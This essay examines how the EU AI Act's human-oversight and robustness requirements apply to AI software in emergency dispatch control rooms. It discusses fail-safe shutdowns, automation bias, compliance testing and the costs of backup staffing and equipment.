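The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes software that prioritises emergency calls or dispatches ambulances as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to emergency dispatch and the other high-risk uses listed in the Act. For AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

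The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and halt the system "in a safe state". Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

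*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely.

Stopping safely is a reasonable aim for a robot arm, but if a control room stops, callers are left without help. A provider could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias to a control room that has no paper cards and no staff who have ever worked without the software. Neither article sets a minimum number of staff, a response time or a drill schedule for emergency dispatch. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and generally requires at least two competent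 people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Emergency services may also have continuity duties under other laws.

AESIA's guidance on the Act fills some of the gap. AESIA says users should know a system's backup and fail-safe plans. It also advises that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is at risk, and shut down automatically if nobody answers within a safe time. In a control room, staff may all be on the telephone and unable to answer, and the shutdown would then remove the software when they were busiest.

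The AI Act's duty on automation bias is also weaker than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for this bias is divided unevenly between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. Providers have to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but awareness may not change what they do. Similarly, the tutorial in Liu's reanalysis did not measurably improve people's answers after misleading advice.

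The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists flawed assumptions about oversight, including that systems will hand unusual cases to people and that operators will have a workable way to override decisions. It also warns organisations against using oversight to shift responsibility for system failures onto the operator. It cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

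Whether oversight works in practice depends heavily on how regulators test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have had training, while an experiment can measure whether overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. The experiment gives much better evidence, but it needs specialists, its results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat it as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest experiments where a checklist leaves doubt, and warn that without concrete standards, nearly any arrangement could pass as compliant.

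Passing the checklist alone would show only that a control room has oversight on paper. If the control room had also sent the right ambulances when their positions stopped updating, its network was cut and its computers were off, it would have good evidence that its fallback mode works, at least for those failures.

### What resilience costs

Spare staff are probably the largest expense. Keeping one extra dispatcher on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. For most of the year the extra dispatcher will seem unnecessary, as Waymo's remote assistants might have before the blackout caused a backlog of requests. The control room can get some value from the spare hours by using them for practice.

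Routine work can also slow down. In the simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the newer safety layer made the car take over 40% longer to pass an obstacle that posed no danger, and in three runs out of ten the car never finished. Practicing without the AI also slows work. If dispatching takes 60 seconds with the AI and 90 without, working manually for one shift in 20 raises the average dispatch time by only 1.5 seconds, but callers during that shift wait half a minute longer unless more staff are on duty.

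Duplicate equipment costs money to buy, update and test, but sharing parts to save money means that one fault can again disable both copies. Nesti and colleagues ran both of their controllers on a single chip, with software keeping them apart. This saves space and power and can keep a software crash in one controller from stopping the other, but both stop if the chip loses electricity.

Every backup also adds a switch that can fail to work or work when it shouldn't. Suppose the control room's software is down for ten hours a year, and each hour with no software does one unit of harm. If a backup takes over successfully 95% of the time, and an hour in fallback mode does a fifth as much harm, the annual harm falls from 10 units to 2.4. If false alarms also trigger the switch 50 times a year, for 15 minutes each, they add 2.5 units. The total is then 4.9, so the backup is still well worth having.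 At about 152 false alarms a year, or three a week, the backup would do as much harm as it prevented, even before counting its cost or the chance that staff start ignoring the banner.
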